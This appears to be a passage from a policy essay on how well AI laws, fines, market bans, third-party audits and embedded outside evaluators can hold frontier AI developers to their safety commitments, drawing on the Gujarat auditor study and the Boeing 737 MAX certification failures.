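The most forceful government action of 2026, the export-control order against Anthropic in June, didn't come from an AI law either. SB 53 has demanded very little by comparison. This supports the fig-leaf argument's claim that current AI laws barely restrain development, but the order also shows that a government can restrain a developer when it has the legal power and wants to use it.

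### When a fine is worth paying

A fine deters a company when the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much, 0.2% of the total, in about 17 hours. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes it in in about ten and a half minutes.

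Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue can release a model a week early by skipping some tests it promised in its framework. If the model brings in $500 million a year, the extra week is worth roughly $10 million. The developer has spent $1 billion on computing power for training. For simplicity, a euro is worth a dollar.

| Rule | Highest fine | Chance of being caught at which the fine cancels the gain |
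|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | None; the gain is larger even if the state always finds out |
| Repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | None |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 10% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3.3% |

The figure for SB 1047 uses the penalties in California's vetoed bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives these as up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For this developer, the vetoed bill's fine would have been a hundred times larger than the one California adopted. A penalty tied to computing cost also rises as models become more expensive to train, while a fixed $1 million fine matters less every year.

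Regulators rarely impose these maximum fines. If the Commission fined the developer a tenth of the maximum, it would have to catch one offender in three to cancel the gain. But a state could treat each broken promise as a separate violation, and ten violations would expose the developer to fines of up to $10 million in California. A finding that a company lied about safety could also lead to shareholder lawsuits and drive away customers.

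The state fines are still large enough to deter some violations. A developer might save $300,000 in staff time by not publishing a framework, but anyone can see that the document is missing, so the chance of being caught is close to 100% and the saving isn't worth a $1 million fine. Skipping an internal test is much harder to detect and may be worth far more. The state laws are therefore likely to make developers publish the required documents, but unlikely to make them delay a profitable model.

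### Losing a market

Being shut out of a market can cost a company more than any fine. If a company with a turnover of €10 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, it takes in about €5.5 million a day there. After 55 days without those sales, it would have lost more revenue than the €300 million maximum fine.

Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. At the end of March 2023 it used privacy law to order the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. By 28 April OpenAI had added an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for people who didn't want it to train on their data, and the authority let the service return. The changes did not address catastrophic risk.

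A market as large as the EU is also difficult to abandon. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still drafting. Two days later he said that the company had no plans to leave.

The threat of a ban works only if companies believe that regulators will carry it out. A ban would hurt not only the developer but also the millions of Europeans who use these models every day, and their employers. The Commission would probably try fines and negotiated changes first. American officials lifted their restriction on Anthropic within weeks. A company might reasonably guess that it can survive a short ban, especially if its rivals' models have the same fault and the regulator would have to ban them too.

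### Who pays the auditor

The best argument for the Illinois audit is that any fine is more effective when more offenders are caught. But an audit raises the chance of being caught only if the auditor looks carefully and tells the truth.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to commission yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor and paid them directly. The system had some formal safeguards, such as a rule that an auditor couldn't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

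The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon afterwards. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

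Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it didn't. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

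This is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can produce nearly worthless reports, and that the remedy can change what the clients do. It doesn't show which part of the remedy mattered most, because the random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, since Gujarat's regulator could cut off their electricity or close them down.

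Under the Illinois law, as in the old system in Gujarat, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer, and Illinois doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can return. Nor does it arrange for anyone to repeat part of the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions, so rivals and critics can at least spot a careless report.

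Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat remedy fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign auditors itself. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them tend to move between the same few employers. After working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

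Repeating an AI audit is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions a second time. A second team could check the company's records and rerun its tests, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is hiding something. The Gujarat method is better for checking whether a developer kept its promises than for judging whether those promises were good enough.

### When the maker checks itself

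The FAA, the American aviation regulator, left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. At first it delegated 28 of the 87 plans for certifying the plane to them, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

During development, engineers let the aircraft's anti-stall software move the tail's horizontal surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original safety assessment. Some FAA engineers didn't learn about the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed training in a simulator.

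In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. Congressional investigators obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Losing a market can cost a company far more than a fine. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The worldwide grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost it roughly $20 billion, about eighty times as much. Even the threat of a grounding had not prevented the mistake, probably because the people who made the decisions didn't expect the aircraft to crash.

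Delegation made sense in itself, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did, just as a frontier developer knows its model better than any official. But the FAA still needed enough staff to notice when a design changed and enough information to know which changes mattered. California's emergency office has far less experience with AI than the FAA had with aircraft, and it depends even more on what the companies tell it.

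### The terms for outside evaluators

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders access on terms that no law required. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six employees of METR received access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, an arrangement the company compared to that of examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

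OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These terms are better than Boeing's arrangement in one important respect, because the evaluators don't work for the companies they evaluate. METR has also said that it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced. But both companies chose their evaluators and decided how much to show them, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be tactful if it wants to keep its access. Investments can also create conflicts. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and if it still holds the stake, the Illinois rule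 on financial interests would prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not OpenAI.

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's conclusion. A government inspector with the legal right to see the evidence could check the conclusion without making the evidence public.

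Neither company has agreed to let an evaluator block a release, and no law obliges them to keep the evaluators on. SB 53 would make it harder to drop them quietly, because it requires large developers to publish, with every new frontier model, a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. If METR lost its access, Anthropic's next report would have to reflect that.
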